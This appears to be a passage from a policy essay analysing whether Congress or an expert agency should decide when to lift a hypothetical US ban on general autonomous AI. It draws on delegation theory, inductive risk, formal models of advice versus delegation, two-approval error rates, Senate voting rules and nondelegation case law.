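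Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, adds that delegation makes a policy more credible only if the agency is not prone to the same changes of mind as the politicians and the politicians cannot influence it. Politicians usually prefer to delegate to people who share their goals, which in this case would defeat the purpose. An agency whose head the president can dismiss at will adds little credibility.

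Formal independence may not be enough either. Majone gives two examples from Europe. Germany's economics minister overruled the national competition authority to let Daimler-Benz merge with MBB. The first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. A legislature can also abolish the agency, but it would have to pass a law to do so, which makes the promise harder to break.

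The more independent an agency is, the less control voters have over it. Majone would make up for this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, hold hearings and defend its decisions in court, so that outsiders can check what it does. These requirements would expose an agency that ignored its own test results, but they work less well for value judgements. If an agency explained why it considers a 1% chance of catastrophe acceptable, people who disagreed would understand its reasoning but still couldn't vote it out.

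The political philosopher Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues from the rights of those who must live with a decision. If a jury convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it is correct. Brennan extends this to government with his competence principle, which requires people who impose high-stakes decisions on others by force to be competent and morally reasonable, and to make each decision competently. The principle covers politicians and officials as well as voters. A Congress that ended an AI ban without looking at the test results would violate it, even if the AI later proved safe.

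In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, Brennan claims only that incompetent people should not have power over others, which leaves open who should. He does not infer that experts should rule, and he agrees with Estlund that a dietitian who knows what you should eat may not force you to eat it.

The jury analogy favours lay decision-makers more than Brennan's conclusion suggests. Most jurors know nothing about forensic science when a trial begins. They become competent to judge the case by hearing the evidence and watching lawyers question the experts. A legislature could meet the same standard if the law made its members consider an agency's report before they voted.

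Brennan lists several systems that give extra power to the knowledgeable. In one, an elected legislature passes all laws, and a second body, whose membership is restricted by competence, can veto them. If Congress could end an AI ban only after an agency recommended it, the agency would have a similar veto. Brennan admits that nobody has tried the most promising of these systems, so evidence about how they perform is lacking. Still, a veto that can only keep a ban in place is easier to defend than a power to end one. The experts could deny people a benefit, which may be a serious harm, but they could not expose anyone to a new danger on their own authority.

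### Can voters set the values while experts supply the facts?

One compromise is for the legislature to set the acceptable level of risk and for experts to measure whether the technology stays within it. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) gives the main reason to doubt that these two jobs separate neatly. Inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough. If their mistakes could hurt people, they can't decide this well without considering which mistakes would be worse.

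A hypothetical law would lift the ban for any AI system that fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 tasks. Testers give each system 3,000 tasks and must choose how many dangerous failures to allow. The table shows the results for two systems, one that fails twice as often as the law permits and one that fails half as often, assuming that failures are independent.

| Failures allowed in 3,000 tasks | Chance that the system that is too dangerous passes | Chance that the system that is safe enough is rejected |
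|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 78% |
| 2 | 6% | 19% |
| 4 | 29% | 2% |

Congress has already fixed the acceptable risk in this example, but somebody still has to choose a row, which sets how many failures to allow. The test results can't settle that choice. Someone who mostly fears lifting the prohibition by mistake will allow no failures, while someone who mostly fears keeping it by mistake will allow four. Douglas explains that with any given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and only a better test reduces both. If the testers ran 6,000 tasks and allowed five failures, the chances of the two errors would fall to about 2% and 8%. But better tests cost money. Douglas cites roughly $3 million for a single two-year cancer study of 200 rats.

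Congress could also write the row into the law, but experts would still have to make value judgements, as Douglas's main example shows. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists have examined the liver slides from that study at least three times, with different results. In 1990 seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request could not agree on how to classify the growths and resorted to majority votes. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

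If pathologists count every doubtful growth as harmless, they will miss some cancers and regulators may protect the public too little, but if they count every one as cancer, industry may face needless costs. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but in this study the highest doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats.

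AI testers will face doubtful cases too. If a model gives a false answer, a tester must decide whether the model deceived the user or made a mistake. Thousands of these decisions could go into a failure rate before anyone in Congress sees it.

Experts also have to choose how to interpret the data. Kociba's team found no significant increase in cancer at the lowest dose. Some scientists concluded that dioxin is harmless below a certain threshold. Others replied that a study with 50 rats at each dose could not detect a 1% increase in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. AI testers face a similar question when they find no dangerous behaviour in a weak system and have to say what this implies about a stronger one.

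The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought scientists should leave the consequences of error to the people who use their results. On that view, testers would report the evidence and Congress would decide whether it was enough. Douglas replies that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable harm. Decision-makers also never see many of the choices scientists make. An agency could partly address this by publishing results under both a strict and a lenient classification. If a system passed under both, the choice between them would not matter. If it passed only under the lenient one, Congress would know it had a value judgement to make. This would work for a few large choices, but not for thousands of small ones.

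Douglas allows scientists to use values in deciding how much evidence is enough, but not to treat their wish that a hypothesis be true as evidence for it. When the uncertainty is very small, values make little practical difference.

The compromise can still work if Congress gives the agency more than a limit on risk. Congress could also specify which mistake is worse and by how much, a weighting that economists express as a threshold for action. It could specify who has to prove what and how the agency should treat doubtful cases. Without such instructions, the agency's staff will apply their own weights, perhaps without noticing.

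### How competent are Congress and the experts?

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees. The office had a board with equal numbers from both parties, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Members now rely on their own staff, committee staff, the Congressional Research Service, and the Government Accountability Office, which set up a science and technology team in 2019. They also hear from companies and advocacy groups with a stake in the result.

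The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that Congress chose not to pay for the ability to judge technical questions, though it is often taken as proof that Congress can't judge them. The 1972 law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it again. That weakens the argument that an agency should decide because it knows more, but Congress would still be short of time, and members might not read the advice.

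AI experts know far more about the technology than elected representatives do, but they disagree about the most important question, which is how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Opinions may have changed since then, but when experts are this divided, whoever appoints an agency's members could largely determine its conclusion.

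Experts have also misjudged how fast AI would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts about the technology's future, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An agency with the same bias might expect to have years to design a test, then find that developers needed it within months. However, the finding concerns what AI can do, so it doesn't show whether experts also underestimate the danger. It also doesn't show that members of Congress would have forecast any better.

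The developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. Outsiders can test a released model, but only its developer has full access to the training data, the weights and the versions in internal use. Hawley's bill would help by letting the Department of Energy demand such material. The department would still need people who could interpret it, and many of them work for the developers or may hope to.

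In the dioxin case, a manufacturer's toxicologists produced the central study, and an affected industry commissioned the review that led to weaker rules in Maine. The pathologists may have been honest, and there was a legitimate reason to look again, because specialists had revised the classification of rat liver growths in the 1980s. But a member of the public could not easily tell whether the revision was honest or made to suit the industry. Moving the decision to Congress does not remove this problem, because Congress depends on the same companies for information.

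### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% wanted superintelligence held back. That figure combines people who said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who said nobody should ever develop it. Both groups support a ban now, but only the first would want a way to end it. The institute campaigns for a ban, which is a reason to look for independent polls with similar results before relying on the exact figure.

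Most Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024, found this view among 62% of the public and 53% of the experts. Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was no higher. Because Pew asked about the government as a whole, the results don't distinguish distrust of Congress from distrust of federal agencies. They are a reason to require two bodies to agree, but they don't show which one people would prefer to have the final word.

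Pew also found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts may be more optimistic partly because they understand better what AI can do, and partly because the people who build AI have benefited from it so far. If the second explanation is even partly right, an agency of AI experts would probably accept risks that most Americans would refuse.

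### People whom neither body represents

Congress answers to American voters, and an American agency answers to Congress and the president. Neither answers to people in Kenya or Indonesia, who could suffer just as badly if lifting the ban proved a mistake. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because the weapons have global reach and most of the people their use would affect have no say. The same is true of AI that developers can copy across borders, whether Congress or an agency ends the ban.

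Future people have no vote either. Ending a ban too early might cause a catastrophe that prevents them from ever existing, while keeping an unnecessary ban might leave them poorer and sicker.

An agency could have some advantage in weighing harm to foreigners and later generations, because its officials would not lose an election for obeying a statute that told them to count it. Majone describes something similar in the European Union, where supranational institutions protect citizens' rights even against the wishes of a majority of member states. But an American agency would have this duty only if Congress imposed it, and voters might then complain that they were waiting longer for cures to protect people who pay no American taxes. Congress could give foreign governments a formal say by making the end of the ban depend on an international agreement. Future people can't negotiate, so Congress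 could at most require the decision-maker to consider their interests.

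## When do formal models favour handing the decision to an agency?

Economists and political scientists have modelled mathematically when to hand a decision to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. In these models, delegation works best when the decision is a matter of degree, such as where to cap computing power, and the agency wants nearly the same thing as the legislature. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to end an entire ban on general autonomous AI, delegating is never better than asking the agency for advice. The examples below use invented probabilities and losses to show how the answer changes with them.

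### How sure should the decision-maker be?

Suppose that ending the ban brings a gain B if the technology is safe and a loss C if it is not, and that keeping the ban brings neither. If p is the probability that the technology is safe, ending the ban has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive only when

p > C / (B + C)

If the loss would be 9 times the gain, the decision-maker should end the ban only when more than 90% sure that the technology is safe. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99%.

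Two members of Congress can therefore disagree for different reasons. Suppose both think the technology is 95% likely to be safe, but one puts the loss at 9 times the gain and the other at 99 times. The first should vote to end the ban and the second to keep it. Better tests could make both sure enough to end it, but no test can show which ratio is right. If they instead agree on a ratio of 99 but disagree about whether the probability is 95% or 99.5%, better tests could resolve their disagreement. This is a reason for Congress to write the ratio into the exit clause and leave the probability to an agency, subject to Douglas's objection about the experts' own values.

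The formula becomes harder to use as the possible loss grows. If the loss is 10,000 times the gain, the threshold is 99.99%, and testers have no reliable way to tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a technology that nobody has used. Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad would never end the ban. The formula also treats the choice as now or never, but Congress could keep the ban for another year and then reconsider.

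In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards. They found that if waiting will bring new information, it has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

For example, suppose that the gain is 100 units, the loss is 9,900 and the technology is 99.2% likely to be safe, just above the threshold. Ending the ban now is worth 99.2 − 79.2 = 20 units. Waiting a year would reduce the gain by 5%, or about 5 units. If research during that year would expose half of the hidden dangers in time to keep the ban, it would also cut the expected loss by half, or about 40 units. Waiting is then worth about 55 units. Under these assumptions, Congress should wait if the research would expose more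 than about 6% of the dangers.

Waiting is useful only if researchers can learn about the danger without building the forbidden system. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest problems appear only in extremely capable systems, research under a ban may miss them, and waiting would bring losses while teaching researchers little. Those losses can also be irreversible, as when people die before a cure arrives. Someone also has to judge each year how much researchers would learn from another year, and an agency is better placed to do that than Congress.

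### Delegating compared with asking for advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed expert who advises a decision-maker with different goals. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) uses a version of this model to compare advice with delegation.

In this version, applied to AI, policy can take any value from 0, a total ban, to 1, no restrictions. The right policy for Congress depends on facts that only the agency knows, and every value is equally likely to be right. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so a policy that is 0.2 too loose causes a loss of 0.04. The agency knows the right policy exactly but prefers one that is looser by an amount b, its bias.

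If Congress delegates, the policy is always too loose by b, which gives a loss of b². If Congress decides without information, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating is therefore better when b is below 1/(2√3), or about 29% of the scale.

Congress could also keep the decision and ask the agency for advice, to try to combine the agency's knowledge with its own goals. In this model, Congress does worse this way than by delegating whenever the advice contains any information. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the best policy for Congress is 0.4. The agency wants 0.5, so it would report 0.5 if Congress took its reports literally. Congress would learn to subtract 0.1, the agency would learn to add more, and exact reports would become worthless.

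With a bias of 0.1, the agency can credibly report only whether the right policy is above or below 0.3. Congress then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 if the policy is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. If the right policy is exactly 0.3, the agency wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it has no reason to mislead. But Congress often misses the right policy by a wide margin, and its average loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating.

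In general, the agency can send N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The loss under advice is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Ottaviani's draft omits the square on N in the first term, which overstates this loss but does not change the ranking. The number of possible messages falls as the bias grows (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*).

The table gives the average loss to Congress in thousandths. "Delegate with a limit" means the agency may choose any policy no looser than 1 − b.

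| Agency's bias | Delegate | Delegate with a limit | Ask for advice | Decide uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 16 | 83 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 8.7 | 31 | 83 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 29 | 61 | 83 |
| 0.30 | 90 | 54 | 83 | 83 |

A limit helps most when the agency is very biased. At a bias of 0.30, advice is worthless and full delegation is worse than guessing, but delegation with a limit is still better than either. A law could set such a limit by letting the agency permit AI models that developers host themselves, while leaving Congress to decide whether to allow the release of weights. Congress can choose the best limit only if it knows roughly how biased the agency is.

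Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar result under more general assumptions. A decision-maker does better by delegating to an agent than by taking the agent's advice, unless their conflict of aims is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. Congress is very uncertain about AI, which is a point in favour of delegating. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this. In its model, a veto is better whenever it deters poor proposals that the agent would otherwise carry out, provided such proposals are common enough. An agency that had to defend its decision before Congress might likewise drop a weak case for ending the ban.

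Some of the assumptions fit an AI ban poorly. One is that the agency knows the right answer exactly, but AI experts disagree about the most basic risks. Another is that a policy that is slightly too loose is as bad as one that is slightly too strict, which is wrong if only the loose one is irreversible. A third is that Congress knows the agency's bias and can rely on it to stay the same, but the next president could appoint a head with a very different view while the delegation was still in force.

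### When the only choice is yes or no

The case for delegation weakens when the only options are to keep the ban or end it. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models a decision-maker who must accept or reject a project after consulting an expert who is biased towards accepting. The decision-maker's threshold for accepting is C/(B + C). The expert's threshold is lower because the expert gets something extra from acceptance.

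Suppose Congress starts out 90% sure that the technology is safe. It considers the loss from allowing an unsafe technology to be 99 times the gain from allowing a safe one, so it needs to be 99% sure before ending the ban. The agency values the gain twice as highly, so it recommends ending the ban once it is 98% sure. Congress hears only the recommendation, so it cannot tell whether the agency is 98% sure or 99.9% sure. If the evidence is distributed as in the model's simplest example, the technology is safe in 99.1% of the cases in which the agency recommends ending the ban. That is above 99%, so Congress should follow every recommendation, even though it would reject some of them if it saw the evidence.

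Delegating would therefore give the same results as asking for advice. If the agency valued the gain three times as highly as Congress does, the technology would be safe in only 98.7% of the cases where the agency recommended lifting the ban. Congress should then ignore the recommendation and keep the ban, and delegating would be a mistake. This becomes true once the agency values the gain 2.2 times as highly as Congress does.

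Advice works better for a yes-or-no decision than on the sliding scale because the agency has only two possible reports, which leaves it less room to exaggerate. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds the same equivalence between advice and delegation in a model where the expert and the decision-maker start from different beliefs. For a single decision to end a ban, then, Congress loses nothing by keeping the final vote, as long as it actually votes.

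Advice is strictly better than delegation if Congress has useful information of its own, such as intelligence about foreign AI projects. Garfagnini and colleagues also found that advice is better than a rule that requires both to vote yes. Under that rule, the agency's vote matters only if Congress also votes to end the ban, so the agency can assume Congress has seen something reassuring, and it becomes less careful.

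That result counts against ratification, but it depends on the model's assumption that the decision-maker wants exactly what is best, so that any rule restraining it does harm. Many people want an agency's approval as well as a vote because they fear that Congress will end the ban before an election or under pressure from industry. The model leaves out that risk, so it cannot show whether the extra approval is worth having.

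### Would the agency do the work?

In the worked examples of delegation and advice above, the agency already has its information. A real agency would have to find out whether the technology is safe, which could take years. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini compare politicians who want to be re-elected with officials who want to look talented to other professionals. They conclude that officials are better for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, especially if a given person's ability is uncertain. Politicians are better when the public's preferences are unclear or may change, or when a policy has to compensate the people who lose from it.

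By these criteria, officials should design and judge the safety tests, while politicians should decide what level of risk is acceptable and what to do for workers whose jobs disappear once the ban ends. Concern for professional reputation is also a less effective incentive when a decision happens only once. A central banker sets interest rates many times, and colleagues can see the results within a few years. The head of an AI agency might decide on the ban only once, and if they keep it, nobody will observe whether the technology would have been safe. An official who cared mainly about reputation could reasonably prefer to keep the ban, because nobody could detect whether that was a mistake.

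In *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987), the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel studied what motivates specialists in a legislature to learn about an issue. If members can amend a committee's bill, they can use what the committee has learned and rewrite the bill to suit themselves. A committee that expects this has less reason to spend years learning. If members must vote yes or no without amendments, as Congress has sometimes agreed to do on trade agreements, the committee keeps some influence over the result. The legislature likes the resulting bill slightly less, but it can gain overall because the bill rests on better information.

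The same reasoning could apply to an agency that recommends ending a ban, although salaries and legal duties also give an agency reason to do the work. But a vote without amendments gives the agency a lot of leverage when the alternative is a total ban. Suppose the deciding member of Congress thinks the right policy is 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the total ban. That member would prefer 0.55 to 0, because it is closer to 0.3. An agency that wants a looser policy could therefore get nearly twice as much relaxation passed as the member wanted. If some of that relaxation were irreversible, Congress could not correct this later.

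### Requiring two approvals

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations in which two evaluators must both approve a project with organisations in which either one can approve it alone. Their evaluators are honest but make mistakes. Suppose that the agency would end the ban 10% of the time when the technology is unsafe, and keep it 20% of the time when the technology is safe. The legislature would make each of these mistakes 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the four possible rules give these results:

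| Who can end the ban | Chance of ending it if the technology is unsafe | Chance of keeping it if the technology is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature alone | 30% | 30% |
| The agency alone | 10% | 20% |
| Only both together | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% |
| Either one | 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% |

The legislature alone is more likely than the agency alone to lift the prohibition by mistake, and also more likely to retain it by mistake. Adding the legislature as a second check on the agency cuts the chance of a mistaken lifting by more than two-thirds but more than doubles the chance of a mistaken retention.

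Which rule is best depends on what each mistake costs and how likely it is to arise. Let r be (1 − p)C divided by pB, where p is the probability of safety before either body has looked at the evidence. Requiring both approvals has the lowest average cost of the four when r is above 3.4. The agency alone is best when r is between 0.52 and 3.4, and letting either body end the ban is best below that. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the ranges are as follows:

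| Probability of safety before either body looks | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 84% | Keep the ban, whatever they conclude |
| 84% to 97% | Require both approvals |
| 97% to 99.5% | Let the agency decide alone |
| Above 99.5% | Let either body end the ban |

If the technology starts out only 50% likely to be safe, two approvals raise the probability to 95%, still short of the 99% threshold. Better tests would help more than a third approval from people reading the same reports. When the technology is almost certainly safe, an extra check mostly delays something useful.

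These results depend heavily on the legislature judging independently of the agency. If the legislature copies the agency, requiring both to approve gives 10% and 20%, the same as the agency alone. If it copies half the time and judges for itself the other half, the figures are 6.5% and 32%. A legislature that judges for itself may still repeat the agency's mistakes if both rely on the developer's data, or if nobody has thought to test for the dangerous behaviour. For the second approval to add protection, Congress would need evidence that did not come through the agency, for instance from a separate laboratory with its own access to the model.

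A second check can also make each checker less strict. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, evaluators who must both approve a project set lower standards than evaluators who can each approve it alone. Suppose the agency becomes less strict because Congress will review its recommendation, and the agency's chance of approving an unsafe technology rises to 20%. Suppose Congress also becomes less strict because it trusts the agency, and Congress's chance rises to 50%. Requiring both approvals would then let an unsafe technology through 10% of the time, which is no better than the original agency acting alone.

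Drafters could instead build the extra checks into the agency. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds that requiring more votes for approval leads a committee to approve fewer bad projects and reject more good ones. If five commissioners each had the agency's error rates and voted independently, a simple majority would approve an unsafe technology 0.9% of the time and reject a safe one 6% of the time. Requiring four votes out of five would change these figures to 0.05% and 26%. Both rules look much better than an agency plus a legislature, but five people who read the same test reports are even less likely to make independent mistakes than two separate institutions.

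Sah and Stiglitz considered organisations that judge many projects, so good and bad results average out. Society might end an AI ban only once, so it would have no other results to offset a 3% chance of irreversible disaster. Nobody can measure either body's error rate in advance, because neither has ever made such a decision.

### How many votes does a repeal need?

A rule that ends the ban unless one of the two bodies objects also requires both to be willing. Sah and Stiglitz show that such a rule is equivalent to requiring both to approve if there are no coordination costs. In Congress the two rules can differ greatly, because a majority that wants to object may not have enough votes to do so.

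In *Pivotal Politics*, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel (1998) explains why a Senate majority may be unable to repeal a ban. Ending debate on a bill takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 opponents can block repeal by refusing to end debate (a filibuster). If the senators are lined up from most opposed to repeal to most in favour, repeal therefore needs the support of the 41st. If the president vetoes the repeal, overriding the veto takes 67 senators and 290 of the 435 members of the House, assuming everyone votes. The deciding senator is then the 34th in the line.

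An expiry date gives the other side the same advantage. The table assumes that the House and the president accept whatever the Senate passes.

| Senators who want the ban to end | If the ban continues by default | If the ban expires by default |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | It continues | Congress renews it |
| 45 | It continues | It ends |
| 55 | It continues | It ends |
| 65 | Congress repeals it | It ends |

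If between 41 and 59 senators want the ban to end, a permanent ban stays in place and an expiring ban lapses. The president's veto can widen this range. A president who has the support of 34 senators or 146 members of the House can keep a permanent ban in place or let an expiring one lapse.

Congress can limit debate on a particular vote in advance, so that a simple majority of senators is enough. That removes the filibuster but not the veto, which is in the Constitution. If an agency recommends ending the ban and the president agrees but 60 senators disagree, the ban continues under ratification because only 40 senators will vote to end it. Under the objection procedure, the ban ends because the 60 senators are 7 votes short of overriding the president's veto.

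An agency with the power to end the ban alone would have the same protection. Its decision would stand unless Congress passed a law reversing it, which would normally take 60 senators and the president's signature. The agency has more freedom when Congress is more divided. Delegation can therefore be hard to reverse even if nothing about the technology prevents this.

Krehbiel's model places members along a single line and treats their preferences as fixed. These assumptions fit a familiar dispute over taxes better than a decision about AI, where opinion doesn't divide neatly by party and a single accident could change 20 senators' minds in a week. The model also leaves out bargaining, though the 41st senator might agree to a repeal in return for something unrelated.

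The biggest problem with relying on the filibuster to prevent Congress from lifting the ban by mistake is that it requires 60 Senate votes whether the evidence of safety is weak or overwhelming. Congress could make the threshold depend on the evidence by letting a repeal pass the Senate with a simple majority if the agency had recommended it. Any other repeal would still need 60 votes, although the Senate could change its own rules.

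## How far may the US Congress hand the decision to an agency?

The US Constitution lets Congress hand over a great deal of a decision, provided the law contains some principle to guide the agency. Formal models of delegation assume no such limit. The Supreme Court has used this limit, called the nondelegation doctrine, to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935. Since June 2026, however, Congress has had much less freedom to decide whom the agency answers to.

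### The trade bans of 1809 and 1810

The oldest precedents concern trade bans that a president could lift or impose by finding that a specified fact was true. In March 1809 Congress prohibited trade with Britain and France, which were both seizing American merchant ships. The law let President James Madison reopen trade with either country by proclaiming that it had changed its decrees so that they no longer violated American neutral trade.

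In April the British minister in Washington, David Erskine, promised that Britain would withdraw its orders on 10 June. Madison immediately proclaimed that trade could resume on that date, and hundreds of American ships sailed. But Erskine had departed from his instructions, and the British foreign secretary, George Canning, disowned the agreement. In August Madison had to proclaim that the British orders were still in force and that the ban applied again.

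Congress had set a narrow, factual condition and Madison acted in good faith, but he lifted the ban by mistake because he certified that France had done something it had only promised to do. An official would make the same mistake by ending an AI ban because a developer had promised to install a reliable shutdown mechanism. This mistake would be harder to undo, because a proclamation could stop further voyages but would not recall copies of a model's weights. A drafter could guard against it by requiring the official to verify that the mechanism exists and works.

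Congress tried the opposite design in May 1810. It reopened trade with Britain and France, but if one withdrew its decrees and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the country that had not. France announced that it had withdrawn its decrees, Madison accepted this in November, and the ban on British goods revived in February 1811. Madison's finding was doubtful too, since French authorities kept seizing American ships.

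Customs officers seized a cargo shipped from Liverpool to New Orleans on the brig *Aurora*. Its owner argued that Congress had improperly transferred its lawmaking power to the President by giving his proclamation the force of law. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court rejected the argument without a recorded dissent. It saw no reason why Congress should not revive a law conditionally as well as outright. By the same reasoning, Congress could provide for an AI ban to end upon one official finding and resume upon another.

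### From tariffs to the intelligible principle

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a law that gave the president more room for judgement. Sugar, coffee and some other goods entered duty-free, but the president had to suspend this exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Although whether a duty is unreasonable is partly a matter of opinion, the majority treated the president as an agent who established that an event had occurred, because Congress had already fixed the consequence. Two justices thought this part of the law unconstitutional.

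The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), another tariff case. Congress had let the president adjust a duty, within limits, to equalise the costs of making a product at home and abroad. A unanimous Court upheld the law because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow.

Some justices think these cases have little bearing on domestic law. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency statute. The majority based its ruling on what the statute authorised and did not decide how much tariff power Congress could have delegated. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress can delegate power over foreign commerce much more freely than power over Americans' life, liberty or property. An AI ban that could send American developers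 to prison is mostly domestic, so on Thomas's view the trade bans are weak precedents for its exit clause.

The same distinction limits the use of *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) as a precedent, though the law at issue otherwise closely resembles an AI ban. Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay if he found that doing so might help end their war, and had let him decide when to lift the ban. The Court upheld the law 7–1, but relied on the president's special role in foreign affairs.

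### How much guidance is enough?

In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Court struck down, 8–1, a provision that authorised the president to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits on each producer. Congress had not specified when he should use this power or required him to find any fact first.

Congress fixed the problem within two months. In the Connally Hot Oil Act, it banned the shipments itself and ordered the president to suspend the ban if he found it was causing a shortage of oil. The ban would resume once he found the shortage was over. Congress thus set both the ban and the condition for suspending it, and left the president only to determine whether that condition was met.

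The other 1935 case, *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, concerned a law that let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries. The law set only a vague standard, and the Court unanimously held that this was too little guidance for so much power. The law in *Panama Refining* had set no standard at all, but the decision it delegated was fairly narrow. An exit clause for general autonomous AI could combine the two problems by delegating a very broad decision with no standard for making it.

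Justice William Rehnquist applied the nondelegation doctrine to acceptable risk in the *Benzene* case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, 1980). Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, under a law that required it to protect workers "to the extent feasible". The Court struck down the new limit 5–4. Four of the five justices in the majority concluded that the agency had not first shown a significant risk at the old level.

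Rehnquist provided the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had used the word "feasible" to avoid deciding whether saving some workers' lives was worth the cost to industry, a choice he believed elected legislators had to make themselves. No other justice joined his opinion, although Chief Justice Warren Burger joined him in a similar dissent the next year. Under Rehnquist's argument, Congress could not leave an AI ban's central choice to an agency. It would have to say how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for the benefits, and could delegate only the measurement.

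By contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Congress's delegation to an agency in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. Scientists had found no level of ozone that was harmless to everyone, so a lower court concluded that the agency had no principle for choosing one limit over another. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected that conclusion. He interpreted "requisite" to mean no more and no less than necessary, and wrote that Congress does not have to specify how much harm is too much.

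Scalia added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and that an agency cannot fix a law that lacks a guiding principle by adopting a sensible one of its own. So if Congress gave the Secretary of Energy no standard for ending an AI ban, the Secretary could not make the exit clause valid by publishing strict safety criteria.

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court came close to changing the doctrine. Congress had let the attorney general decide how a new sex-offender registration law applied to people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld this 5–3, but Justice Samuel Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, said he would reconsider the whole approach if a majority were willing. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Chief Justice John Roberts, proposed a stricter test under which Congress could let the executive fill in details or find the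 facts on which a rule depends, but would have to make the policy judgements itself. Gorsuch cited *The Brig Aurora* as an example of permissible fact-finding, so even this test leaves room for a trigger finding.

Commentators expected the doctrine to revive after *Gundy*, according to the Harvard Law Review's case note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), but it did not. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the commission charge telecommunications companies to subsidise services for poor and rural customers. Congress had told the commission to collect a "sufficient" amount. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, read this to mean that the commission may collect no less and no more than its subsidies require. Congress had also specified who should benefit and what kinds of services qualified.

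The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on the charges. Kagan replied that courts applying their rule would uphold a law with a cap too high to restrain anyone, and strike down one with strict limits in words. The drafter of an exit clause therefore doesn't need numbers to satisfy the current doctrine, and numbers alone may not restrain the agency. Congress must set a general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power.

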